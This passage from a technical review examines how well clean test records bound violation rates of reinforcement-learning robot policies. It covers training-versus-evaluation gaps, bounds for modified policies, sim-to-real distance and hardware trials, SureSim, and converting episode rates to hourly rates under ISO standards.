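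A team should therefore count interventions as well as violations. In a deterministic simulator with a working filter, an unfiltered policy can violate a constraint only from a starting state where the filter would have intervened. If the filter never intervened in 299 independent episodes, the unfiltered policy's probability of a violation per episode is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. S-3PO was far from this standard on the eight-hazard task, where the filter still intervened on about 3% of steps, compared with 34% for TRPO.

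### Gaps between training and evaluation

Even without a filter, the costs in training and evaluation can differ. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms in *SafeOR-Gym* on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power generators, restocking a supply chain and maintaining compressors. They compared the average cost in the last round of training with the average over ten evaluation episodes, and called a gap significant if it was more than 100 and more than 30%.

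Some of the algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn only from episodes run by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms also learn from stored episodes of earlier policies. The table counts how many of the eight tasks have a significant gap in cost.

| Class | Algorithm | Tasks with a cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy, small constrained updates | CPO | 0 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 |
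| On-policy, penalty or switching | P3O | 4 |
| | CRPO | 0 |
| Off-policy, Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | 2 |
| | DDPG-Lagrangian | 0 |
| Off-policy, feedback controller | SAC-PID | 1 |

Ramanujam and colleagues suggest a different cause for each class. An off-policy algorithm learns from episodes stored under earlier policies, so it may misjudge the cost of its current policy. P3O penalizes cost, but the penalty may adapt too slowly when a small change in the plan suddenly makes it infeasible. They attribute any gaps for CPO and FOCOPS mainly to cautious updates that hold back reward, rather than to failures to meet the constraint. That explanation does not fit FOCOPS well, because FOCOPS had significant gaps in cost on three tasks. The counts seem to reflect differences between individual algorithms more than differences between classes.

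A gap can go in either direction, so these counts do not show that evaluation was less safe than training. They also leave out some gaps that matter. The cost budget was 25, so a policy whose cost rose from 20 in training to 110 in evaluation would go from safe to far over budget without a significant gap. All but one of the tasks were also deterministic, and if the policy is too, ten evaluation episodes from the same start amount to a single trial.

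### The safety paradox

An absence of violations during training can hinder the training itself. Ma and colleagues had noticed that the ordinary cost signal disappears once an agent stops encountering danger. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects a feasibility function, a learned estimate of the states from which the policy can stay safe.

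Their main example is

F(x) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation and γ is a discount factor just below 1. F is close to 1 if a violation is imminent and 0 if one never comes. A simple way to estimate it is to run K episodes from x and average γᴺ. Yang and colleagues proved that the expected relative error of this estimate is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

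where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N.

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the error is at most 9% if violations come after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20 steps. If a safer policy raises the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 200, the limit on the error rises to about 61,500%, which is too large to be useful. A second theorem gives conditions under which a safer policy has a larger standard deviation. The paradox is that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which worsens the estimate of where safety is possible, and the next update relies on that estimate.

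The theorems are narrower than the name suggests. They give only an upper bound on the error, and a higher bound does not prove that the error is larger. They also apply only to states from which the policy will eventually commit a violation. From states where it never does, every sampled γᴺ is zero and the estimate is exact. The second theorem also assumes that the policy moves closer to a violation at least half of the time, which fits a nearly safe policy poorly.

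Yang and colleagues train a second policy that breaks the constraint on purpose while staying similar to the main one. When more than 95% of the states in recent data look safe, the second policy collects half of the new samples. The algorithm then reweights those samples because the main policy would have produced them less often.

The tests covered 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task, and the cost still spiked at the end of training. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold on most tasks. It also brought the errors of the feasibility function closer to zero on the four tasks where they were measured. The main policy's cost was near zero on every task and, on average, the lowest of the nine algorithms compared, while its reward was close to the highest. The second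 policy also makes the data more varied, which may explain part of the gain.

This method takes the opposite approach to S-3PO. It deliberately incurs many violations during training, which makes the final policy safer. Yang and colleagues intend it only for simulators, where violations do no damage.

Freezing a policy prevents further updates from making it worse. A system that keeps learning after deployment lacks this protection, and its record of zero violations comes from a policy that it may soon replace.

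### Why earlier policies do not add to n

A training run may contain thousands of clean episodes, and it is tempting to add them to the test. If policy k has violation probability pₖ, the chance that all n episodes are clean is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ,

where p̄ is the average of the pₖ. For a fixed sequence of policies, the rule of three therefore bounds the average violation probability of all the policies that ran. It does not bound that of the last one.

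Suppose that 10,000 training episodes contain no violations. The earlier policies never commit one, but the last update goes wrong, and the final policy has a 20% chance of a violation in each episode. It ran for only ten of the episodes, so there was an 11% chance of seeing no violations from it. Pooling all 10,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate. This bound is correct for the average rate across training, which is 0.02%, but it is too low by a factor of more than 600 for the final policy, which is the one the customer receives.

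Training often makes the last policy at least as safe as the average policy during training. But the cost spikes and the Lagrangian swings are exceptions, and the test has to establish whether the last policy is one too.

The team can still use old episodes if it weights each one by how much more or less likely it would be under the new policy. But when no episode contains a violation, the estimate of violations under the new policy is zero whatever the weights. The uncertainty in that estimate depends on how strongly the new policy favours actions that the old policies rarely took.

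### Carrying a bound over to a modified policy

*SPoRt* (2025) turns this idea into a bound. It starts from a base policy with a known limit on its violation probability and asks how bad a modified policy could be. Let α be the largest value, over all states and actions, of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the base policy).

The probability of a whole episode is the probability of its start, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the state that follows. The starts and the following states have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when one divides the two results. Only the ratios of action probabilities remain, and each is at most α. An episode of T steps is therefore at most αᵀ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the episodes that contain a violation gives

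p(new) ≤ αᵀ × p(base).

The exponent makes this bound loosen very quickly. Suppose that the base policy has completed 10,000 clean episodes, so that its own bound is 0.03%. The bound for the modified policy is then:

| Largest ratio α | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.030% | 0.033% | 0.081% |
| 1.01 | 0.033% | 0.081% | above 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.078% | above 100% | above 100% |

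With 1,000-step episodes, a new policy that makes some action 1% more likely at each step than the base policy does could be up to 21,000 times as likely to cause a violation. Using this ratio bound to show that the new policy's violation probability is at most 1% would require about 6.3 million violation-free episodes from the base policy, while testing the new policy directly would require 299. The ratio bound makes sense when the team has to know something about the new policy before running it, and when episodes are short or the change is tiny.

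A guarantee that relies on the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the old policy's cannot cover some very common modifications. If a team removes the noise from a policy with continuous actions, the new policy puts all of its probability on one exact action, which the old policy had zero probability of choosing, so the ratio is infinite. The ratio is also infinite if engineers compress a noise-free policy's network and its output changes slightly.

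### A guarantee for every update

Another approach is to control each update so that training moves from one safe policy to the next. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) calls a method "anytime" if the policy meets its constraints after every update, so a team can stop training at any point.

Let V be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a policy is within budget when V ≤ 0. Their algorithm looks for the change ξ to the policy's parameters that is closest to the direction of fastest improvement in reward, subject to

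aV + ∇V·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V, ‖ξ‖ is the size of the change, and a and b are positive constants. When V is well below zero, there is room for changes that raise the cost a little. At V = 0, any change has to lower it. The algorithm estimates V and its gradient from episodes and can reuse those of earlier policies by weighting them. With enough episodes, a safe policy leads to another safe policy with whatever probability the user chooses. The proof assumes that V is smooth and that, from any policy exactly on the budget, some small change would reduce the cost.

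*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to constraints on a probability, such as a requirement that at least 99% of episodes stay safe throughout. It also allows for the biased estimates that PPO and similar algorithms use. If the first policy is safe, V stays below a small margin over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the chance of error allowed for each update. The margin depends on the bias and the sampling error. The result requires bounded estimates, small enough steps, and a solution to the constrained problem at every update.

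This guarantee covers every policy in the sequence, so it also covers the last one if the team deploys it with the same randomness and in the same environment. For 1,000 updates at 95% confidence overall, with a sampling error of 0.01 and outcomes between −1 and 1, the formula requires about 226,000 episodes per update just to estimate V. For the gradient of a network with 10,000 parameters, it requires about 4 billion if each component of the estimate is also between −1 and 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof then no longer guarantees the confidence level. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the training did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. A customer for one of those policies would still need a new test of the final version.

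## From simulated tests to hardware

Even a team that deploys exactly the policy it tested has usually tested it in a simulator. The fourth premise of the deployment argument is that violations occur as often in the simulator as in the real world. Roboticists call the difference between a policy's simulated and real-world behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

### Adding the gap to the bound

A policy and a simulator together define a probability distribution over episodes, where an episode includes everything that happens from the reset to the end. The same policy in the real world defines another distribution. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set A of episodes:

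TV = max |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|, over all sets A.

The episodes with a violation are one such set, so

p(real) ≤ p(sim) + TV.

If a policy completes 1,000 simulated episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on p(sim) is 0.3%. If the distance between simulation and hardware is 2%, the bound on p(real) is 2.3%. A million clean episodes lower the bound on p(sim) to 0.0003%, but the bound on p(real) is still just over 2%.

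Suppose that 2% of real episodes take place on a reflective floor, which the simulator never contains, and that the robot always hits something there. Then the real violation rate, p(real), is 2% even if the simulated rate, p(sim), is zero. If the policy copes well with reflective floors, p(real) may be zero too, but the team cannot tell from the simulated record which case it is in.

Small errors in the simulator also build up over an episode. Suppose that the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most ε, whatever the current state and action. Imagine the simulator and the real robot running side by side from the same start and sharing as much of their randomness as possible. At each step they part with a probability of at most ε. They therefore stay together for all T steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the distance between whole episodes is at most

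1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

For an episode of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.1% allows a distance of up to 63%. To guarantee a distance of at most 2%, ε has to be about 0.002%.

For physical systems, total variation distance can be large even when the simulator is nearly accurate. If a simulated robot always rolls exactly 10 cm per step and the real one always rolls 10.1 cm, their episodes never coincide, so the distance is 100% and the bound is useless. An evaluator can get a smaller distance by describing episodes more coarsely, for example by recording only how close the robot came to an obstacle. The coarsest useful description records only whether a violation occurred, and the distance is then |p(real) − p(sim)|, which the team does not know.

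Simulation alone cannot measure the gap between the simulated and real violation rates. Suppose the simulated rate is practically zero and a team wants to show on hardware that the gap is below 2%. At 95% confidence, the team needs 149 physical episodes without a violation, and those episodes would bound p(real) at 2% even without the simulator. A simulated record can reduce the number of hardware trials needed only if there is some other reason to trust the simulator, such as evidence that it predicted the violation rates of similar policies on similar tasks.

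### Twelve matched settings

Peng and colleagues collected evidence of this kind for their robot-arm benchmark. They ran three of the models they had trained on safe demonstrations (π₀.₅, π₀ and GR00T N1.6) both in simulation and on a physical arm. One task was to retrieve an object from clutter. The other, a shortened version of a longer task, was to open a drawer and keep its path clear.

Each model attempted each task in the original scene, and again after either recolouring the target object or moving the objects. This gave twelve settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical episodes in each. Each entry below gives the number of episodes with a violation, first in simulation and then on hardware.

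| Task and scene | π₀.₅ | π₀ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Drawer, original | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

Across the twelve settings, the simulated and physical rates of task success had a correlation of 0.91. For safe success, meaning that the arm completed the task without a violation, the correlation was 0.88, and the three models ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware every time. For violations, the correlation was only 0.09. In the drawer task, changing the scene made violations slightly rarer for all three models in simulation, but on hardware it made them much more common for two models and much rarer for the third.

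Small samples explain little of the low correlation. With only 30 episodes in each setting, random variation in the measured rates pulls the correlation towards zero. Based on the binomial distribution, chance accounts for about 14% of the variance between settings in simulation and 7% on hardware, and correcting for it raises the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.10. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.09, chance would have to account for about four-fifths of the variance in both domains.

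This correction assumes that episodes within a setting are independent. The physical episodes repeated a few fixed arrangements, so a change in the lighting or the camera could have affected a whole batch, as probably happened in the T-shirt experiment of Kress-Gazit and colleagues. That would add noise the binomial calculation leaves out.

The small number of settings matters more. With only twelve, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.51 to 0.63, and it should be wider because the settings share three models and two tasks. The true correlation could be moderately high, so the experiment cannot show that the simulated violation rates are worthless, though it gives no reason to rely on them.

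The counts in the clutter task are much stronger evidence. The simulator produced no violations in 180 episodes, which puts an upper bound of 1.7% on the violation rate there. The physical arm produced 57 in 180, or 32%. The same three models had also completed 2,475 clutter episodes without a violation in the benchmark's main simulated runs, which covered 55 tasks with several changes of scene. A customer who saw only those runs would have had no warning of the violations on the physical arm.

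There were 53 physical violations in 90 episodes with the changed scenes, compared with four in 90 with the original scenes. The total variation distance is at least the difference between the simulated and physical violation rates, which is an estimated 59 percentage points for the changed scenes.

Differences in scoring may explain part of this. An automatic monitor judged the simulated episodes, while a human operator judged the physical ones, and the physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. The operator may have counted events the monitor would have ignored, but an operator who was simply stricter would probably have found more than four violations in the original scenes.

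The simulator did reproduce one kind of failure. GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the physical arm. Engineers can learn from a simulated failure even when the simulator poorly predicts how often it will happen.

The correlation of 0.91 for task success does not bound the hardware rate either. If the hardware rate were always ten times the simulated rate, the correlation would be 1, but a simulated rate of 3% would mean 30% on hardware.

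### Five hundred trials with a wheeled robot

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger hardware test in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained a policy to drive a small wheeled robot to a goal through a simulated arena 10 metres square with eight cylindrical obstacles. Their algorithm limits the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes rather than over all episodes. They then put the policy on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, and ran 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

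| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Trials with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all trials | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, trials with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate rose almost fivefold, but the safety rate hardly changed, and He and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps its safety margins on a real robot.

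The two results are compatible because the safety rate is the percentage of states along the robot's path that pass a reachability check, while the collision rate is the percentage of trials that end in a collision. A state passes if small sensor errors could not lead the policy to an action that causes a collision within the next control interval. A trial can last 300 steps and contain only a few failing states before it ends in a collision. On the physical robot, 91% of the states in trials with a collision still passed.

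The rate for trials that reached the goal was 99.9%. If all trials had the same number of states, the overall rate would be about

0.92 × 99.9% + 0.08 × 91.0% = 99.2%,

which matches the published figure. Eight collisions in every hundred trials therefore lower the safety rate by only about 0.7 points. The simulated results show the same insensitivity. A policy trained with TD3, an algorithm that ignored cost in this comparison, collided in 15% of its episodes and still had a safety rate of 98.4%.

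The published collision rate implies about 40 collisions in 500 trials. Misreading 99.2% as the chance of a collision-free trial would suggest only four. If the trials were independent, the collision rate on hardware is at least 6% with 95% confidence, well above the 1.7% in simulation. The simulated rate is less certain because it comes from ten fixed pairs of start and goal and has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so the exact size of the increase is unclear.

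He et al. attribute the lower success rate on hardware to sensor noise, delays and similar difficulties. The physical robot was also a different model from the simulated one. The experiment does not separate these causes, so a team cannot use it to predict the gap between simulation and hardware for another robot or another room.

### Ten flights and a circuit

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for a four-rotor drone in stages progressively closer to real flight. The drone has to fly to a goal between vertical cylinders. They trained the policy in a simulator that can calculate how a small change to the policy would alter the flight, which makes learning faster. In that simulator, the drone's centre of mass entered an obstacle in 0.44% of 10,240 test scenarios.

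The next test used Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, together with the flight-control software that runs on the real drone. Over 100 flights, the deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 18.8 mm in Gazebo, up from 0.1 mm in the training simulator. The worst was 97.1 mm.

A physical drone then flew through 10% of those test cases, with no observed incursions. If that means ten flights, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an incursion is 25.9%. The result is therefore compatible with the 0.44% rate from the training simulator and with rates many times higher. The bound also assumes the ten cases were a fair sample of the hundred.

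In a later, harder test, the drone flew a continuous circuit of twelve legs around four closely spaced obstacles. It reached every goal, but on one leg it entered an obstacle by up to 8 cm. If the legs were independent trials, one incursion in twelve would give an upper bound of 34% on the violation rate per leg. But they were consecutive parts of one flight around the same obstacles, so even that bound is optimistic.

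The physical tests also covered only part of what a drone has to do in use. A motion-capture system and the drone's own motion sensors tracked its position, and the policy received the positions and sizes of the obstacles in advance. The physical obstacles stood in for the cylinders described to the policy, because building exact copies was impractical. The results are therefore evidence about flight and control, but very little evidence about whether a drone could find the obstacles with a camera. Clearance is measured from the drone's centre of mass, so a rotor could touch an obstacle without counting as an incursion unless engineers allow for the drone's width.

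Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's map to absorb the errors they saw in Gazebo. A margin of 97.1 mm, the greatest depth recorded, would have covered all 100 flights. The exact bound for a clean record applies even though this margin was set from the same flights. With 95% confidence, at most 2.95% of similar flights would exceed the margin. This bound covers only flights in Gazebo, so an engineer would have to add a further margin for whatever Gazebo leaves out.

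### Training with a penalty for uncertainty

A team can also try to allow for the gap during training, usually through domain randomisation. The team trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for properties such as mass and friction, and hopes that the real world will resemble one of them.

Using many simulators works less well for safety constraints, because the constraint applies to the average over all of them. A policy with no cost in half of the simulators and a mean cost of 40 in the rest averages 20, which is within a budget of 25, but it will exceed that budget if the real robot behaves like the second half.

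As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from a bound on how much higher the real cost can be:

C(real) ≤ C(sim) + γL/(1 − γ) × D.

Here C is the expected discounted cost, and C(sim) is that cost averaged over the randomised simulators. D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. For the robot that rolls 10.1 cm instead of 10 cm, this distance is 1 mm, while the total variation distance was 100%. L is the largest rate at which the expected future cost in the real world changes with the state.

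The bound comes from replacing the simulator with the real world one step at a time. If a replacement moves the next state by a distance D, the expected future cost changes by at most L × D. Adding up these changes over all later steps, with discounting, gives the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. If the simulator's predictions are off by 5 mm on average, and moving the robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 2, then the real cost can exceed the simulated one by

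99 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.99.

If a collision has a cost of 1, a policy with zero cost in simulation could have an expected discounted cost of almost 1 on the real robot.

L can also be very large. In a deterministic world where a collision has cost 1 and a near miss has cost 0, moving the robot slightly can turn a near miss into a collision. The expected cost then jumps, no finite L exists, and the bound does not apply. Costs that rise gradually near an obstacle, or some randomness in the robot's movement, can avoid this problem.

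Nobody can calculate L or D without data from the real system, so As and colleagues replace them with something that they can measure in simulation. At each step, they take the current state and action and predict the next state with several simulators that have different physical properties. They then add up the variance of these predictions over all components of the state. Training uses the penalised cost

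c + λv,

where c is the ordinary cost, v is this total variance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that wants to stay within budget must now avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. In their example of a four-legged robot, disagreement was highest when the robot stumbled or flipped over. The method needs no other change to the training process, which makes it easy to add to an existing one.

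As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget in simulation with a sufficiently large penalty also meets it in the real world. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the worst discrepancy between any of the simulators and reality. They show that the penalty λv is large enough for a suitable λ if this discrepancy is bounded. In practice, they choose λ empirically.

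The weak point is using disagreement between simulators to estimate their error, because they can all share the same error. If the real robot trails a cable that none of the simulators includes, they may all agree on where the robot will go next, making v zero, and all be wrong. The penalty reflects only the uncertainties that the engineers thought to include.

The variance penalty can also be too small when the simulators nearly agree. If the spread of their predictions shrinks from 1 cm to 1 mm, the variance falls by a factor of 100, but the real error may fall only by a factor of ten. A value of λ large enough for stumbles may therefore be too small for ordinary walking, where small errors can still add up. Raising λ helps, but it also makes the policy avoid places that are uncertain in simulation but safe in reality.

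As and colleagues tested the method on two physical robot platforms. They report that its policies met their cost constraints there without further training, whereas plain domain randomisation could underestimate the real cost. This supports using the penalty in training. However, the constraint limits the mean cost to a positive budget, so neither the theorem nor these tests show that violations are absent.

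### Combining simulated and physical trials

If a team has a few physical trials and many simulated ones, it is tempting to put them all into one sample. This would be a mistake, because 60 physical episodes would have almost no influence on a pool with 2,000 simulated ones, and the result would simply repeat the simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a method, SureSim, that uses the physical trials to correct the simulated ones:

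1. Draw n + N test scenes at random from the range of situations in which the robot will work.
2. Build a simulated copy of each scene, run the policy in it, and give the result a score f between 0 and 1.
3. Choose n of the scenes at random, run the physical robot in them too, and give each result a score Y.
4. Take the average simulated score over all n + N scenes, and add the average of Y − f over the n paired scenes.
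5. Calculate a confidence interval with a method that is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores in a known range.

The average of Y − f estimates the simulator's bias. If the simulator is too optimistic by 0.1 on average, the first average will be too high by 0.1, and adding the second will remove that error. The estimate is therefore correct on average however poor the simulator is, and a poor simulator only widens the interval.

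With a very large N, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the n differences, and their variance is

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f,

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the physical and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation from scene to scene. Paired runs help only if this variance is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of the physical scores alone. That requires ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y), or more than 0.5 when both scores vary equally.

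The researchers tried this with a physical arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other small objects. They scored how much of the task the arm completed, so their results measure performance rather than violations. Each row below uses 60 paired trials.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Mean physical score | Variance of physical scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
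| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four start positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first test, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Based on the variances alone, they would be expected to save almost half of the hardware trials. The actual saving is smaller because an interval that is valid for small samples must also allow for large differences that by chance did not appear in the 60 pairs.

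To get a correlation of 0.70, the researchers used the same random seeds for the policy in the simulator and on the robot. For each physical start, they also ran the simulated policy from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores, because a single simulated run poorly predicted a single physical run.

When the hardest start position was excluded, π₀ almost always succeeded. The few failures in simulation involved different objects from the few failures on hardware, so the simulator's errors added more noise than information. Safety tests are usually like this, because a good policy rarely commits a violation.

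The same calculation works for violations if Y and f are 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a policy violates in 10% of physical episodes, and that a team has 200 paired scenes and as many extra simulated ones as it likes. The value of those 200 pairs depends on what the simulator predicts:

| Simulated violations | Variance of differences | Physical trials that would be as informative |
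|---|---|---|
| in 10% of scenes, including 80% of those with a physical violation | 0.04 | 450 |
| in 10% of scenes, including half of those with a physical violation | 0.10 | 180 |
| in 10% of scenes, unrelated to the physical violations | 0.18 | 100 |
| in no scenes | 0.09 | 200 |

The simulator in the third row has exactly the right violation rate, but using it wastes half of the hardware trials because it predicts violations in the wrong scenes. A team could have avoided this loss by deciding in advance to use only the hardware results. SureSim also has a conservative version that allocates three-quarters of the permitted chance of error to the combined interval and a quarter to an interval based on hardware results alone.

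The last row is the relevant one for a zero-violation record. If no simulated episode contains a violation, every f is zero, and the estimate is the average of the physical results. Sixty physical episodes without a violation give an upper bound of 4.9%, and SureSim cannot lower that bound however many violation-free simulated episodes are added. The simulator can contribute only if it produces violations and they tend to occur in the same scenes as the real robot's violations.

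SureSim needs the simulator to predict individual scenes. The correlations that Peng and colleagues calculated do not show whether it can, because they compare average rates across twelve settings. A simulator could predict every average perfectly and still be wrong about which episodes go badly.

The theorem behind SureSim also requires that the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the physical ones. The experiments used simulated copies of about 120 real objects, generated from photographs, and 2,100 additional objects from an existing library. In the second test, π₀ had an average simulated score of 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The difference may be due to chance. But if the library objects are harder, they lower the estimate by almost 0.05, and the paired trials do not correct this. In a safety test, a library of easier scenes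 would make the policy look safer than it is.

An older method, control variates, combines the same two kinds of data but estimates uncertainty from the variance in the paired sample. In the researchers' tests, its intervals could miss the true mean more often as the number of simulated episodes grew. If no violations were observed, its interval would have zero width, like the interval based on the normal distribution.

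Testing in a second simulator cannot replace the physical trials. When π₀ was run under two lighting settings of one simulator, with one setting treated as the real world, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Over the same four start positions, the correlation between the simulator and the physical arm was 0.59. Two simulators can share the same simplified contact physics and missing objects, so a policy that transfers easily between them may still fail on the robot.

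## Longer exposure and changed conditions

The fifth premise of the deployment argument is that use stays within the exposure and conditions of the test. A test can satisfy the first four premises and still cover only a fixed number of short episodes under one set of conditions. A robot in service may run for far longer, while its loads, sensors and surroundings change.

### What a clean record predicts

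If each episode has violation probability p, the chance of at least one violation in m future episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. After n clean episodes, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At that value, the chance of a violation in the next m episodes is

1 − 0.05^(m/n),

which is 95% when m = n. A policy that has just completed 1,000 clean episodes could therefore have a 95% chance of a violation in the next 1,000, and the bound would still be correct.

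A uniform prior gives a much lower figure. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over the posterior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m episodes are clean. The predicted chance of a violation is therefore m/(n + m + 1), or about one half when m = n. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), found the same even odds for software that runs continuously. Under a prior meant to express complete ignorance, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing.

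The table applies both formulas to a record of 1,000 clean episodes.

| Future episodes | Chance of a violation if p equals the 95% bound | Predicted chance with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The middle column uses only the highest value of p that the record does not reject. Only 5% of policies with that value would complete the test without a violation. The right column averages over all values of p and gives more weight to those that make a clean record likely.

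The middle column suits a regulator who wants a limit that holds without assumptions about the policy's origin. The right column suits an insurer who must set aside money for expected claims, but only if the prior is realistic. When m = n, the Jeffreys prior gives a 29% chance of a violation in the next m episodes instead of 50%. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 policies, most of the clean records belonged to policies that violate in 4% of episodes. There, a policy with 100 clean episodes has a 61% chance of a violation in the next 100.

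Even without a prior, a team can bound how often the whole procedure goes wrong. Suppose the team tests a policy for n episodes, releases it only if all of them are clean, and then uses it for n more. If x is the chance that n episodes are clean, the chance that the policy passes and then commits a violation in use is x(1 − x). This is at most a quarter, which occurs when the policy passes half of the time. Policies at the 95% bound are much more likely to commit a violation once released, but so few of them pass that the combined chance is under 5%.

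If the period of use is ten times as long as the test, this limit rises from 25% to about 72%. To claim with 95% confidence that a period of use has at most a 5% chance of any violation, a team needs a clean test about 58 times as long as that period. For a fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a week, the team would need about three million clean test episodes to make this claim about one year of use.

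### From episodes to hours

Safety requirements for machines usually limit failures per hour, so an evaluator has to convert. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did this for control software that processes K inputs per hour. If the software fails on each input with the same small probability p, the chance of a failure within t hours is

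1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The product Kp is the failure rate per hour. The same conversion works for episodes if K is the number of episodes per hour.

For a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds, and 10,000 clean episodes amount to 139 hours. The bound of 0.03% per episode becomes about 0.022 violations per hour, or one every 46 hours. At that rate, an eight-hour shift has a 16% chance of a violation.

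The conversion assumes a constant hazard rate. In reliability engineering, the hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time for a system that has not yet failed in its current run. If it is constant, a robot six hours into its shift is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started, and a hundred runs of one hour provide the same evidence as one run of a hundred hours.

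Many physical failures do not follow this pattern. Motors heat up, batteries run down, and small errors in a robot's estimate of its own position add up. A robot that passes obstacles with 10 cm to spare, and whose position estimate drifts by 1 cm a minute, will hit something about ten minutes into every run. In a 50-second episode the drift stays below 1 cm, and each reset removes it. A million collision-free episodes would total 13,900 hours and would appear to bound the collision rate at one in 4,600 hours.

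The length of the run also matters when the hazard rate rises more gently. If the rate after t hours is ct, for some constant c, the chance of a violation in a run of T hours is 1 − exp(−cT²/2). Making the run 100 times longer multiplies the exponent by 10,000. An upper bound of 0.03% on the chance of a violation in a 50-second episode therefore allows a chance of up to 95% in an 83-minute run, compared with up to 3% if the hazard rate is constant.

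Short episodes can also exaggerate the danger. Some simulators start the robot close to an obstacle, so a policy might violate a constraint in the first few seconds of 1% of its episodes and never later. An eight-hour run with a single start would then have a 1% chance of a violation. A calculation that assumes a constant rate would treat the run as 576 episodes and give a 99.7% chance.

The simplest way to avoid assuming a constant hazard rate is to make each test as long as a run in service. If 299 eight-hour runs (2,392 hours) pass without a violation, the violation probability per shift is at most 1% with 95% confidence, however the hazard rate changes during a shift. For a rate that varies with time, Butler and Finelli describe another approach, in which the tester puts the system into a random state typical of a given moment in its mission and tests it from there. In a simulator, a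 team could save states from several long runs and use them as starting points. But it would have to test from many such moments, and the saved states would include heat, drift and wear only if the simulator models them.

### The rates that safety standards require

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, has five performance levels, a to e. People usually quote level d as an average of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made level d the default for safety-related control. ISO revised that standard in 2025, so designers need to check the current edition for the level each function requires.

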